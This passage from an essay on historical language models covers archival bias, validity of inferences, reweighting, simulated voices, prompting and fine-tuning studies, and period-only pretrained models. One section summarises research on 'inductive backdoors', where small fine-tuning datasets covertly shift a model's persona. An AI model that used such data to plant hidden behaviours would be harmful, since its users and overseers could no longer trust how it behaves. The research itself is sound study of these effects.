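The skew is larger beyond Britain and the United States. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a participant at a Zurich workshop on historical models, argued that such models can never be neutral reconstructions. In this argument, unequal survival of archives, unequal digitisation, the dominance of a few languages and unequal access to computing all shape the result, which can then reproduce colonial hierarchies. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* classes 27 percent of the world's documented languages today as vigorous in daily life but almost absent from the digital world, and traces the pattern back to colonial rankings of languages.

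The dispute over *sati*, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' pyres, shows how the selection of texts can distort a moral question. The reformer Rammohun Roy attacked the practice in a Bengali tract in 1818 and soon published an English version. The British governor-general banned it in Bengal in 1829. A model trained only on English would have Roy's translation and many official papers, but much less of the Bengali and Sanskrit argument Roy was answering. It could easily present the dispute as one between British humanity and Indian custom, with Roy as an exception. The widows themselves left almost no writing in any language.

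Officials wrote most of the files in colonial archives. Digitisation would not change that, though it would change who can read the files and perhaps what they notice in them. Some historians still hope it will narrow the gap. *What is digital global history now* describes Richard Drayton and David Motadel as optimists who want to speed up digitisation and return digital copies of former colonial archives to their countries of origin.

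### Poibeau's ladder

In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues from these biases that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have shaped, and do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" to help researchers decide what they may infer from such a model, with separate levels for claims about texts, discourse and populations. Wife sales can illustrate each level.

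A textual claim might be that reports of wife sales in a particular set of newspapers from 1820 usually call the sales disgraceful. Anyone can check this by reading the newspapers. If the claim is based on a model's output, the researcher also has to show that the model represents those newspapers accurately, for instance by testing it on issues left out of its training data.

A claim about discourse concerns what people could say in public and what others expected them to say, such as the claim that respectable writers of the 1820s were expected to condemn wife sales. To support such a claim, a researcher needs many authors, in several genres and of different politics. The researcher also has to remove duplicates, because newspapers of the time copied paragraphs from each other, so fifty reports might come from one reporter. The way dissenters wrote is also evidence. If everyone who defended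 the custom began by apologising for it, the expectation was probably real.

The broadest claim would be that most English people in 1820 thought wife sales wrong. More newspapers cannot establish this, because the people who held such sales rarely wrote for them. The researcher needs other evidence, such as what people did. At Ashbourne in Derbyshire in 1819, a crowd thwarted a magistrate's attempt to stop a sale. He later said he doubted his right to prevent such sales, because they rested on a custom that the people had preserved. One crowd doesn't show what the majority thought, but it is reason enough not to assume that the English in general shared the writers' condemnation.

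Surviving texts can sometimes partly reveal the moral views of the wider population. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with roughly 390,000 signatures, so opposition had spread far beyond abolitionist pamphleteers. The petitions don't show what percentage of the population opposed the trade, because nobody counted the people who refused to sign, and organisers mostly sought the signatures of men.

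The ladder is also useful for reading research proposals. For example, comparing models tuned with and without New Woman novels would show how the novels affect a model's writing about marriage. A claim that the novels changed what wives and husbands thought is about a population and would need other evidence. Underwood and colleagues accept a similar limit in *Chronologic*, which relies mainly on published writing and therefore disproportionately on elite experience. They think a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build.

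Historians have no direct access to past minds either, as a defender of simulation could point out, and they can still infer what a population believed from the traces it left. But when historians move from texts to claims about a population, they bring in fresh evidence, such as the petitions or the crowd at Ashbourne. A model's answers add no fresh evidence, even if the question is asked two hundred times, because everything in them comes from texts the model already had.

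### Why reweighting fails

Survey researchers often correct unbalanced samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Michael Varnum suggested in an interview with Scientific American that researchers might treat the answers of historical models similarly. This could help if, for example, a tenth of a population wrote nine-tenths of its surviving texts and disagreed with everyone else about some practice.

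| Group | Share of population | Share of texts | Approve of the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing elite | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 10% | 20% |

If each text gives its author's real opinion, the approval rate in the texts is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

while the rate in the population is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

A reader of the texts would conclude that most people approved, when fewer than a quarter did. The correction gives every text from group *g* the weight

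w(g) = population share of g ÷ text share of g.

Each text's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the texts. An elite text gets 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and any other text gets 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Applying these weights restores each group's population share and returns the estimate to 24 percent.

Under this correction, each text from outside the elite counts 81 times as much as an elite one, so the estimate depends heavily on a small part of the collection. By a standard approximation, 1,000 texts weighted this way are about as informative as 123 people chosen at random.

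The method fails when a group left almost no texts. Suppose farm servants are 30 percent of the population and wrote two of the 1,000 texts. Each of those texts gets a weight of 150, and if one of the two authors had held the opposite view, the national estimate would move by 15 percentage points. If the servants wrote no texts, the formula divides by zero. In the original example, a researcher who had just the elite texts could say only that national approval lay between 6 and 96 percent.

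Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who wrote resembled those who didn't. A labourer who published a memoir had often risen socially, found a patron or undergone a religious conversion. If 40 percent of the few non-elite writers approved of the practice but only 20 percent of their whole group did, the weighted estimate would be 42 percent instead of 24, and researchers could not detect the error from the texts.

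Simulated answers make this worse. A researcher can ask a model to answer as 500 laundresses and fill the empty row of the table, so that the formula can be calculated. But much of the model's information about laundresses' opinions comes from what employers and novelists wrote about them. Weighting the answers by the number of real laundresses then counts the elite's idea of these women as the women's own views.

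### Giving voices to people the record left out

Breen argues for inventing some of the missing voices. He rejects the "chat with Abraham Lincoln" products sold to schools, because a model has no access to Lincoln's inner life. He would instead build composites of ordinary people from probate inventories, parish registers, court testimony and account books. His example is a debate among a thousand simulated French people of the late eighteenth century, from day labourers to parish priests, about whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen calls the result "structured speculation" and says it would not tell us what really happened in 1789.

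Historians could test this proposal. In the spring of 1789, communities across France drew up lists of grievances for the king, the *cahiers de doléances*, and tens of thousands survive. Although local lawyers shaped many of them, a researcher could withhold the lists from the simulation and see whether the simulated peasants complain of the same taxes and dues. The lists hardly ever ask for an end to the monarchy, so if a simulated village votes for a republic in 1789, the simulation probably reflects the politics of 1792.

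Trouillot provides arguments both for and against simulating the views of enslaved people. He wrote that an account of a strike has to include the workers' own reasons, because workers kept home by snow are not on strike. By the same logic, a history of slavery that leaves out what the enslaved thought of it is incomplete, even if its figures are good. But he also imagined a writer who describes a massacre, invents archival documents to support the story and publishes it as history, and he said this writer has produced "a fake" and not a work of fiction. By that standard, a novelist may simulate an enslaved woman, but a researcher who enters her answers in a table of results as those of a respondent comes close to producing a fake.

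The American scholar Saidiya Hartman has tried to work between these positions. Her 2008 essay "Venus in Two Acts" is about two girls who died aboard a slave ship and barely appear in the surviving trial record. Her method, "critical fabulation", imagines what might have happened while keeping readers aware that the archive can't confirm it, and she refuses to give the girls a finished story. Chatbots are badly suited to this restraint, though people who build simulated voices could cite her as a precedent. Developers train chatbots to answer the question, and a fluent answer hides the gap in the record that Hartman wanted readers to see.

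Polay and colleagues object on similar grounds. They argue that absence from the record is itself evidence, and that interpreting it takes expertise the model lacks. A plantation ledger that gives a woman's price but no surname is good evidence of her owner's moral outlook, and an invented monologue would distract from it. They point out that historians already recover such lives by reading colonial ledgers for what their writers did not mean to reveal and by working with oral traditions. In *Dispossessed Lives* (2016), Marisa Fuentes follows an enslaved runaway called Jane, known from a newspaper advertisement, through the streets of Bridgetown in Barbados, and describes much of what Jane risked without inventing any speech for her.

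The case against invented voices is therefore much stronger for the enslaved than for Breen's French villagers. Ledgers record enslaved people's age, price and work but not their reasons, so a model would have to take those from the published narratives of people who escaped, from slaveholders' descriptions or, in a present-day model, from recent novels. The narratives are the best of these sources, but the people who wrote them were a small and unusual minority, and many wrote for abolitionist readers. A researcher can check a simulated villager's complaints against the lists of 1789, but no comparable record exists for most enslaved people, so a researcher who invented their answers could not tell which were wrong.

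## Asking or fine-tuning a present-day model to speak for an earlier period

In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures let users chat with simulations of famous dead people. Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* reported that these included Gandhi, Einstein and Princess Diana, and that users could pay to talk to Hitler. Apple's store listed the app as educational and suitable for children aged nine and over. Users soon posted conversations in which leading Nazis seemed contrite. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reproduced one post whose author joked about learning that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, "regrets everything he did".

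Some reports describe remorse, but according to The Jerusalem Post, the app's Himmler and its Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, denied any part in the Holocaust. Both accounts can be true, because a model's output is partly random and it may answer the same question differently each time. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the app gave each kind of answer.

Denial has at least some historical basis, since the Nazi regime hid the killing from the public, but remorse has none. In October 1943, Himmler plainly told SS officers at Posen that they were exterminating the Jews, called the killing a page of glory in their history and praised them for having remained decent. A faithful simulation of Himmler among his own officers would have to reproduce that pride and that idea of decency.

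Henry Ford is a less clear-cut case. According to an article on Bunk, Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Ford about his antisemitism, and it answered that his reputation rested on "a few isolated incidents". Cooper said it was as if all the app's simulated figures had "hired the same PR consultants". Ford's newspaper ran a weekly antisemitic series from May 1920 to January 1922, but Ford published an apology in 1927. A simulation of Ford in 1921 should therefore defend the articles, while one set six years later might well disown them.

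The cause of this blandness is hard to identify because users see only the replies. The developer had added safeguards against hate speech, according to Mezha.Media, and each chat opened with a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The underlying model's post-training may also have softened the replies, as may the large amount of modern writing that treats these men as having something to apologise for. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that later information can also enter through a system's safety components, and that telling a model to stay in period doesn't show that it has done so.

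### What a prompt changes

Telling a present-day model that "this passage comes from a book published in 1913" makes it more likely to use the vocabulary of such books. A good prompt can draw out a great deal of period detail, such as prices, politicians and arguments about votes for women, because the model's training text includes many digitised books from the time.

The training text also includes a great deal of later writing about 1913, and the same prompt brings that forward too. As a simplification, suppose that the text after the prompt could come from either a writer of the period or a later writer imagining it. Then

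P(answer | prompt) = P(period writer | prompt) × P(answer | period writer) + P(later writer | prompt) × P(answer | later writer)

In an invented example, 10 percent of period writers and 70 percent of later ones would have a shopkeeper of 1913 support votes for women. If the prompt makes the model four times as likely to imitate a later writer as a period one, the simulated shopkeeper supports the cause 58 percent of the time. A real model needn't separate the two groups so neatly, but the calculation helps to explain why the wording of a prompt might matter. A sentence like "You are a shopkeeper in 1913" is typical of modern classroom exercises, games and historical fiction rather than of anything written in 1913, so it may well steer the model towards modern ideas of the period.

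*TimeCapsule* (2026) compares the usual result to "costume drama", in which the style is historical but the characters think with present-day assumptions. Prompted models also make more obvious mistakes. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, had five models narrate a game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna in 1936. The models usually named the right murderer but also introduced people who were already dead, such as the physicist Ernst Mach, who died in 1916.

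### Dating and rating the imitations

Underwood and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. They first tested how old the models' prose looked. Because people are poor at dating short passages, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate publication dates, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then had several models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914.

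One passage, on early cinematography, ended with the writer about to discuss cold light in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued with the benefits of soft light for "wildlife and candid human photography", which sounds like a modern camera guide. GPT-1914, the team's small period-trained model, wrote about collodion paper and gelatine plates. Its vocabulary fit the period, but its advice about temperature made little sense.

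To compare the estimated dates of real and generated passages, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of dates for the real passages, Q the distribution for a model's continuations, and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 when the two sets of dates have the same distribution, and reaches its maximum (1, with base-2 logarithms) when they don't overlap at all. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one period passage and 0.350 after seeing twenty, so extra examples brought no improvement. Most of its continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about two thousand pairs of passages and continuations, scored 0.002. The gap between those last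 two figures is too small to mean much, and the judge could probably get by on coarse features of style.

The team therefore turned to human readers. They chose 250 period passages on subjects that people understand differently today. For example, an encyclopedia entry placed Alsace in Germany, another text described the disease beri-beri as a fungal infection, and descriptions of non-European places included generalisations about race. For each passage, the researchers wrote a question it might answer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs. They trained five versions, leaving a different fifth of the pairs out of each, and asked each version only the questions left out of its training.

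Three experts then judged whether each model's answers were plausible for a writer of 1914. In a separate test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to a question, three from models and one from the period, and tried to pick the real one.

| Source of the text | Divergence from period prose | Rated plausible | Picked as authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | not tested | 48.3% | 4% |
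| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.310 to 0.350 | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80.0% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | not tested | not tested |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 0 by definition | not tested | 56% |

The ratings for the prompted models are probably too high. For some models, up to a fifth of the answers contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914". The raters did not mark these down, even though a writer in 1914 could not have named something that nobody had yet discovered.

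In the picking test, random guessing would have given each source 25 percent of the choices. The fine-tuned model got more than that, but of the 128 choices that went to either it or the real passage, 83 (65 percent) went to the real one. A perfect imitation would have got an even split. The test doesn't show why experts chose the real passage more often. They may have noticed a modern attitude in the model's text, or only an odd rhythm.

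The finding that prompting can't produce period style came from GPT-4o, now an old model, and no longer holds. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues report that when GPT-6 is asked for a text from 1884, a judge usually dates the result to within four years of that. But the newer models exaggerate whatever departs from present-day norms, so women in simulated nineteenth-century fiction may be too pious. These errors of attitude remain, and the better style makes them harder to spot.

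### How prejudiced should a writer of 1914 be?

The experts who rated plausibility found the work difficult and often had to look things up. They agreed on 79.4 percent of answers, which sounds respectable. But they called answers plausible about twice as often as implausible, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

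The reported kappa of 0.554 implies that the experts would have agreed about 54 percent of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was a little over halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

Factual questions caused trouble, but a reference book can settle a question such as who governed Alsace. Attitudes were harder to judge. Underwood and colleagues ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

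Simulated answers are hard to judge partly because educated people of the time disagreed widely. In 1911 the anthropologist Franz Boas argued in *The Mind of Primitive Man* that race did not explain the different achievements of peoples. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of the same year stated as fact that Black people were mentally inferior to white people. An expert who reads an answer resembling either view has no grounds to call it impossible for the period.

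Genre also matters, since a missionary's letter home and a government report on the same colony would express prejudice differently. The experts had their own expectations too. A reader who expects everyone in 1914 to be openly racist might reject a genuine passage as too mild and accept a caricature. The experts judged no real passages in that test, so nobody knows how many they would have called implausible.

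The 80 percent figure calls for caution because it measures whether answers fell within a wide range that modern experts could accept. A model could score well by being mildly prejudiced in every answer, though real writers of 1914 varied much more.

### Telling a model to forget

A more explicit prompt tells the model that its knowledge stops at a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* They sorted their questions by how knowledge from after that date could enter the answer.

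Some questions asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president of the United States, with the cutoff set in 2022. The models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5 percent of the time. Other questions asked what a word meant before it gained a new meaning. For example, with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The models succeeded on these questions about 70 percent of the time.

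In the hardest group, the question did not mention the later event but the answer depended on it, and the models succeeded only 19.2 percent of the time. For example, anyone asked in 2018 when Tokyo would hold the Olympics would have said 2020, but the pandemic delayed the Games until 2021. To answer correctly, a model has to recognize that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic, that the pandemic came after the cutoff, and that without it the Games would have followed their usual four-year cycle. It is much easier to associate Tokyo with 2021, and nothing in the question indicates that this date relies on later knowledge.

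Moral hindsight often works like the Olympics question. In 1913 Parliament passed the Mental Deficiency Act, which let the authorities confine people they classed as "feeble-minded", partly to stop them having children. Suppose a user asks a model for an English doctor's opinion of the Act in 1913. The question mentions nothing later than that year. But much of the horror people now feel at such policies comes from what Nazi Germany did with similar ideas, and that horror can shape the answer even if it never mentions Germany.

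Some people opposed the Act at the time, including the Liberal MP Josiah Wedgwood, who fought it in the Commons as an attack on individual liberty. Someone from the period could therefore have given an unfavourable answer, and a researcher would have to look at the model's reasons and at how often it answered that way. Gao and colleagues tested facts and word meanings, so their result applies to moral views only by analogy. If anything, the moral case looks harder, because a calendar is enough to work out when the Olympics should have been, but there is no comparable rule for removing the influence of the Second World War from an attitude.

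Models that DeepSeek and OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the hard group. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 to 72 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 48 to 53 percent, against 12.5 to 20 percent for the ordinary models in the same comparison. But in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on a version of the same questions from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. They suspect that the longer reasoning brought in facts from after the cutoff.

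Asai and colleagues got better results by instructing the model to restate its cutoff in a sentence, recall relevant facts from before that date, and only then answer. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 66.4 percent. They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, with the cutoff set at or before the year of the event. The plain instruction worked 72 percent of the time and the new one 89.5 percent, so the model still failed on about one in ten questions that named the event it was supposed not to know about.

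A user could adapt the method to morals by having the model list the arguments people made about the Mental Deficiency Act in 1913 before it speaks as the doctor. This seems worth trying. But the list would still come from a present-day model, which might give Wedgwood more prominence than he had in the debate because later readers agree with him.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning on enough period text might displace a model's later knowledge. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on language. They divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods of about ten million words each. For each period, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 by training a small set of added weights, and also trained a small model from scratch.

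The researchers then removed the last words of example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and had the models fill the gaps. The dictionary dates each sense of a word, so they could see when a model used a sense that arose after the period it was meant to represent. In one sentence the missing word was "pound", in a modern sense connected with cars. The Llama model tuned on texts from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" as the most likely answer, while the small model trained only on those texts ranked it as unlikely.

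The fine-tuned models also carried present-day grammar into earlier periods. Speakers today accept "Only Nina ever falls asleep" but not "Even Nina ever falls asleep". The fine-tuned models preferred the "only" version at least 92 percent of the time in every period. The small models trained from scratch never preferred it for 1820–50, then did so 33, 82 and 91 percent of the time in the next three periods. Their general command of grammar improved only slightly over the same span, so a poor grasp of grammar is unlikely to explain the earlier results. Fittschen and colleagues caution that the shift may belong to their collection of books and not to English as a whole, but the fine-tuned models did not reproduce it in either case.

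The fine-tuned models were more fluent, scoring 80 to 84 percent on a broad grammar test against 67 to 72 percent for the small models. A researcher who wants convincing period prose might reasonably choose fine-tuning. But leaked modern meanings are a serious problem for moral questions, because moral words also change their senses. In 1820 "discrimination" usually meant good judgment, and a man of discrimination was admired. A fine-tuned model could use the word in a well-formed period sentence while its later sense still affected what came next. Tuning on much more text, as ProgressGym did for each century, may reduce the influence of these later meanings.

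### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far beyond the topics its examples cover. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other things, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

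Training makes the example answers more probable, and it probably does so by shifting the model towards the century that most texts with such names come from. The model could learn each old name separately, but this general shift makes all of them more probable at once. The result suggests that the model had already linked the features of the period, and that training on a few of them was enough to make the model produce the rest.

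Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find more cases. The search produced thousands of small datasets, typically of about 150 questions and answers, that changed a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their apparent subject. The researchers searched for eight behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona. They found the datasets by fine-tuning a very small model, then tested them on five others. 85 percent of the nineteenth-century datasets had a detectable effect on all five. However, the effects in the collection were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

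The 81 questions that Ye and colleagues used to detect the persona can't show whether these personas have nineteenth-century morals. The questions cover the year, the reigning monarch, the fastest way to send a message, the price of bread and the cause of disease. The closest to a moral question is one about what would be "a fair day's wage". The scoring instructions give full marks to a reply dated June 1874 that mentions the morning post arriving by pneumatic dispatch. A model could earn those marks even if it had no view on child labour or a thoroughly modern one.

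The features that the old bird names bring up may also come partly from modern writing about the period. One test would be to ask the persona about a practice that later generations attributed to the Victorians, such as covering piano legs for modesty. If it confidently defends the practice, it is drawing on the later legend.

### Period manners or period morals

The best evidence on how deeply a model adopts a historical character concerns factual beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. They collected false statements that each character would have believed. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light.

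A detailed prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 give answers that fitted the character's identity every time. The researchers then inserted one of the old beliefs into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model maintained the belief only 14.2 percent of the time. When asked a further question that depended on the belief, it reasoned consistently from that belief 34.5 percent of the time. It often gave up the claim while still talking like Darwin.

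Chatbots' ordinary tendency to defer explains some of this, since the same models defended only 65 percent of the true statements that their characters would have believed. But deference alone can't explain why they defended only 14 percent of the period errors. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. On a scale where typical falsehoods score 0 and typical truths score 1, fine-tuning raised the period beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it.

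Moral views may behave differently, because "slavery is wrong" isn't true or false in the way that a claim about light is. Still, the same challenge is easy to apply to them. A Manchester mill owner who employed children in 1840 had often heard objections and had answers ready about family earnings and foreign competition. If a simulated mill owner apologises at the first objection and promises to reconsider, the model has imitated the manners of the period but not its moral outlook, and is still responding like a customer-service assistant. The simulated Himmler in the 2023 app failed in much the same way.

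Heavier training makes a character defend its beliefs more firmly. Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a short description of each person's voice and outlook, had another model produce answers to match, and trained Llama 3.3 to prefer those answers to its own. It then defended the period beliefs 62 percent of the time. But the character's beliefs all came from a modern description and a present-day model's elaboration of it, so a mill owner made this way might hold firm under questioning and still be defending opinions that no real mill owner held.

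## Training a model only on texts from the period

Prompting and fine-tuning leave later attitudes in a present-day model, so several groups have trained new models on old text alone. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, and published enough detail to show where modern influence can still get in. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth helped to build Ranke-4B, a family of such models. Liu (2026) attempted the same for Classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918.

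| Model | Parameters (weights) | Training text | How it learned to converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | Answers built from the words of period documents |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 | Period manuals, then present-day models as judge and conversation partner |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, mostly English, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Fine-tuning on pre-cutoff texts only, according to its makers |
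| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words of English, 1800–1875 | It only continues text |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese from before 1840 | It only continues text |

### Finding texts and dating them

Luo and colleagues took 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text from Harvard Library's digitised books. The rest comes from British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers, pamphlets and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trials are among the few texts in which servants and labourers account for their own conduct, and they make up 0.07 percent of the collection. Unlike TypewriterLM, Talkie and Ranke-4B were also trained on newspapers.

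Library catalogues date most books by year of printing, but they may date journals and other serials by the year the series began. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, so a volume from the late twentieth century could be mistaken for an eighteenth-century text. When Luo and colleagues asked an early version of TypewriterLM about the Civil Rights Act, it generated an answer claiming that the Act of 1964 had "abolished segregation" and "expanded freedom of choice". They traced the answer to a probable source in that journal, a passage crediting Martin Luther King's movement with the Act. The model had also learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia from a survey of mineral resources that began in 1882.

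The House journal contained a moral judgment as well as a fact. A researcher who asks the model about the Civil Rights Act will notice the leak at once. But the same volume could also make the model slightly more likely to call segregation unjust in answers that mention nothing after 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked in this way and that their tests would miss them, because finding them would require someone to elicit particular answers and judge each one.

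For Ranke-4B, Göttlich and colleagues drop documents whose dates seem uncertain in the source, and use the latest date when there are several. This is sensible, but it probably excludes some cheap and ephemeral print, which libraries tend to catalogue less carefully. Liu had to leave out 825 undatable Chinese books and notes that this biases the collection against poorly documented genres.

The Chinese case shows how serious dating errors can be. The open collections of premodern Chinese carry no publication dates, so Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection in effect ended in 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model a list of Qing reign names up to the one current in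 1840, the model's most probable next character was the first in the name of the reign that began in 1851.

Liu then had a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classify 9,643 books based on their title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its prose entered the training text. A second program deleted paragraphs containing late reign names, publishers' names or modern scholars. After this cleaning, the telltale character fell from first place to 203rd.

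Liu's audit of the cleaned collection is a useful example for other projects. Liu looked for signs of late text other than the names the program had deleted, since searching for those names would only confirm that the program had run. Liu found at least four books that may date from after 1840, prefaces and notes from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. *TimeCapsule* uses a weaker check. It reports that no year after 1875 appears in its training text and takes this as confirmation that the text is isolated from later periods. But Luo and colleagues mention that a TimeCapsule model still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which this check would miss because it contains no year.

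### Scanned print and later additions

Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Using simple rules to delete garbled text raised the figure to 68 percent. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but the team found that they tend to insert modern facts, so it is building its own OCR system for historical text.

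Luo and colleagues dealt with bad scans mainly by excluding them. They kept only Harvard books with a recognition score above 92, rejoined words that the software had split at line ends, and dropped short or garbled fragments. Such a threshold favours well-printed books over ballads, handbills and cheap radical papers, so it may tilt the model towards the opinions of people who could afford good printing. However, the team did not study how the mix of texts affects the model.

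The next step is to remove what later owners and editors added to the texts. The TypewriterLM team used rules to delete library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits. Introductions and footnotes are the most troublesome additions for simulating a period's morals. A modern editor who introduces a slaveholder's memoir often tells readers what to think of slavery, and the model may be trained on the introduction and the memoir as one document.

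For Talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that uses sequences of words to identify and remove whole documents that seem to have been written after the period. It could easily miss a short later preface in a long book. It could also wrongly remove work from the 1920s, because some writers then discussed birth control or racial equality in phrases that became common only later. Losing their work would make Talkie more conservative than its period. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier let later text through, but they report no check for wrongly removed documents.

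### Vocabulary and pretraining

A model needs a fixed vocabulary of tokens before training begins. The usual method starts with single characters, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is 32,000 for both TypewriterLM and TimeCapsule. A modern vocabulary would split the old spelling "connexion" into "con", "nex" and "ion". A period vocabulary makes learning more efficient, but it probably affects expressed morals less than any other step, since tokens have no meaning until training links them to each other.

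Pretraining works as it does for any other model, except that the text soon runs out and has to be reused. Training went through TypewriterLM's collection about 2.6 times and Lüshi-1840's almost five times.

The Ranke-4B team saved money by training one model on text up to 1900, then training a copy for each cutoff on 20 billion tokens of text from 1900 up to that date. The shared starting point also helps with moral questions. If the 1913 and 1946 versions answer a question about empire differently, the difference should come largely from what people wrote between those years, provided that both versions had the same conversational training afterward.

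The team also kept duplicate documents, reasoning that a text found in several collections had circulated more widely in its own time. That is partly right, but libraries also digitise books that became famous later. A philosopher few people read in 1900 could therefore influence the model as much as a best-selling preacher.

### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

To find out whether a cutoff has worked, researchers can measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They gave each model the words "What do you think about the following event", followed by a description and the year, and scored only the description and year. The score is

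bits per byte = −ln P(text) ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

where P is the probability the model gives the scored text. The less probable the text, the larger −ln P becomes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result into bits. Dividing by the length, at one byte for each ordinary letter or space, makes it possible to compare long and short descriptions, and models that split text into different tokens.

For a description of 60 bytes, or about eleven words, a −ln P of 51.4 gives a score of 51.4 ÷ (0.693 × 60), or 1.24, and a −ln P of 66.5 gives a score of 1.60. These scores are close to TypewriterLM's averages for events before and after 1913, respectively. A description that scores 1.60 is about 3.6 million times less probable than one of the same length that scores 1.24, or roughly four times less probable per word.

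Talkie's average rose from 1.14 before its cutoff to 1.61 after it, and TimeCapsule's rose from 1.65 to 1.96. The period-trained models' curves began to climb around their cutoffs, while a present-day Llama model's curve stayed fairly flat over the same years, so the cutoffs are at least roughly real.

However, the measure can't pinpoint a model's cutoff. When Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on Talkie with nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times, the rise was especially steep in the 1950s and 1960s, decades after the cutoff. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain much of this, since descriptions of those years often mention satellites and nuclear tests. A model can also assign a sentence a low probability just because it is written in Wikipedia's style.

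Liu ran a better-controlled test on chronicles of imperial China that historians compiled after 1840, comparing Lüshi-1840's surprise with that of a present-day model. The ratio between the two was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The ratio between present-day models hardly changed. Liu then trained two smaller models on the same books, but gave one of them an extra 2.7 percent of text, mainly court records of the later reigns. The ratio rose by a factor of 1.33 for the model without the extra text and 1.16 for the model with it. Their results diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin, so the measure responds to what a model's sources cover.

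It also showed that Lüshi-1840's coverage of events ends nearer 1820 than 1840, because the court compiled its chronicle of the reign of 1821 to 1850 only in 1856. The model may therefore lack things that people knew in 1840, which could distort a moral simulation. In 1836 one Qing official proposed legalising opium, and in 1838 another proposed executing its users. Any official in 1839 would have known about that dispute, but the model may contain little of it.

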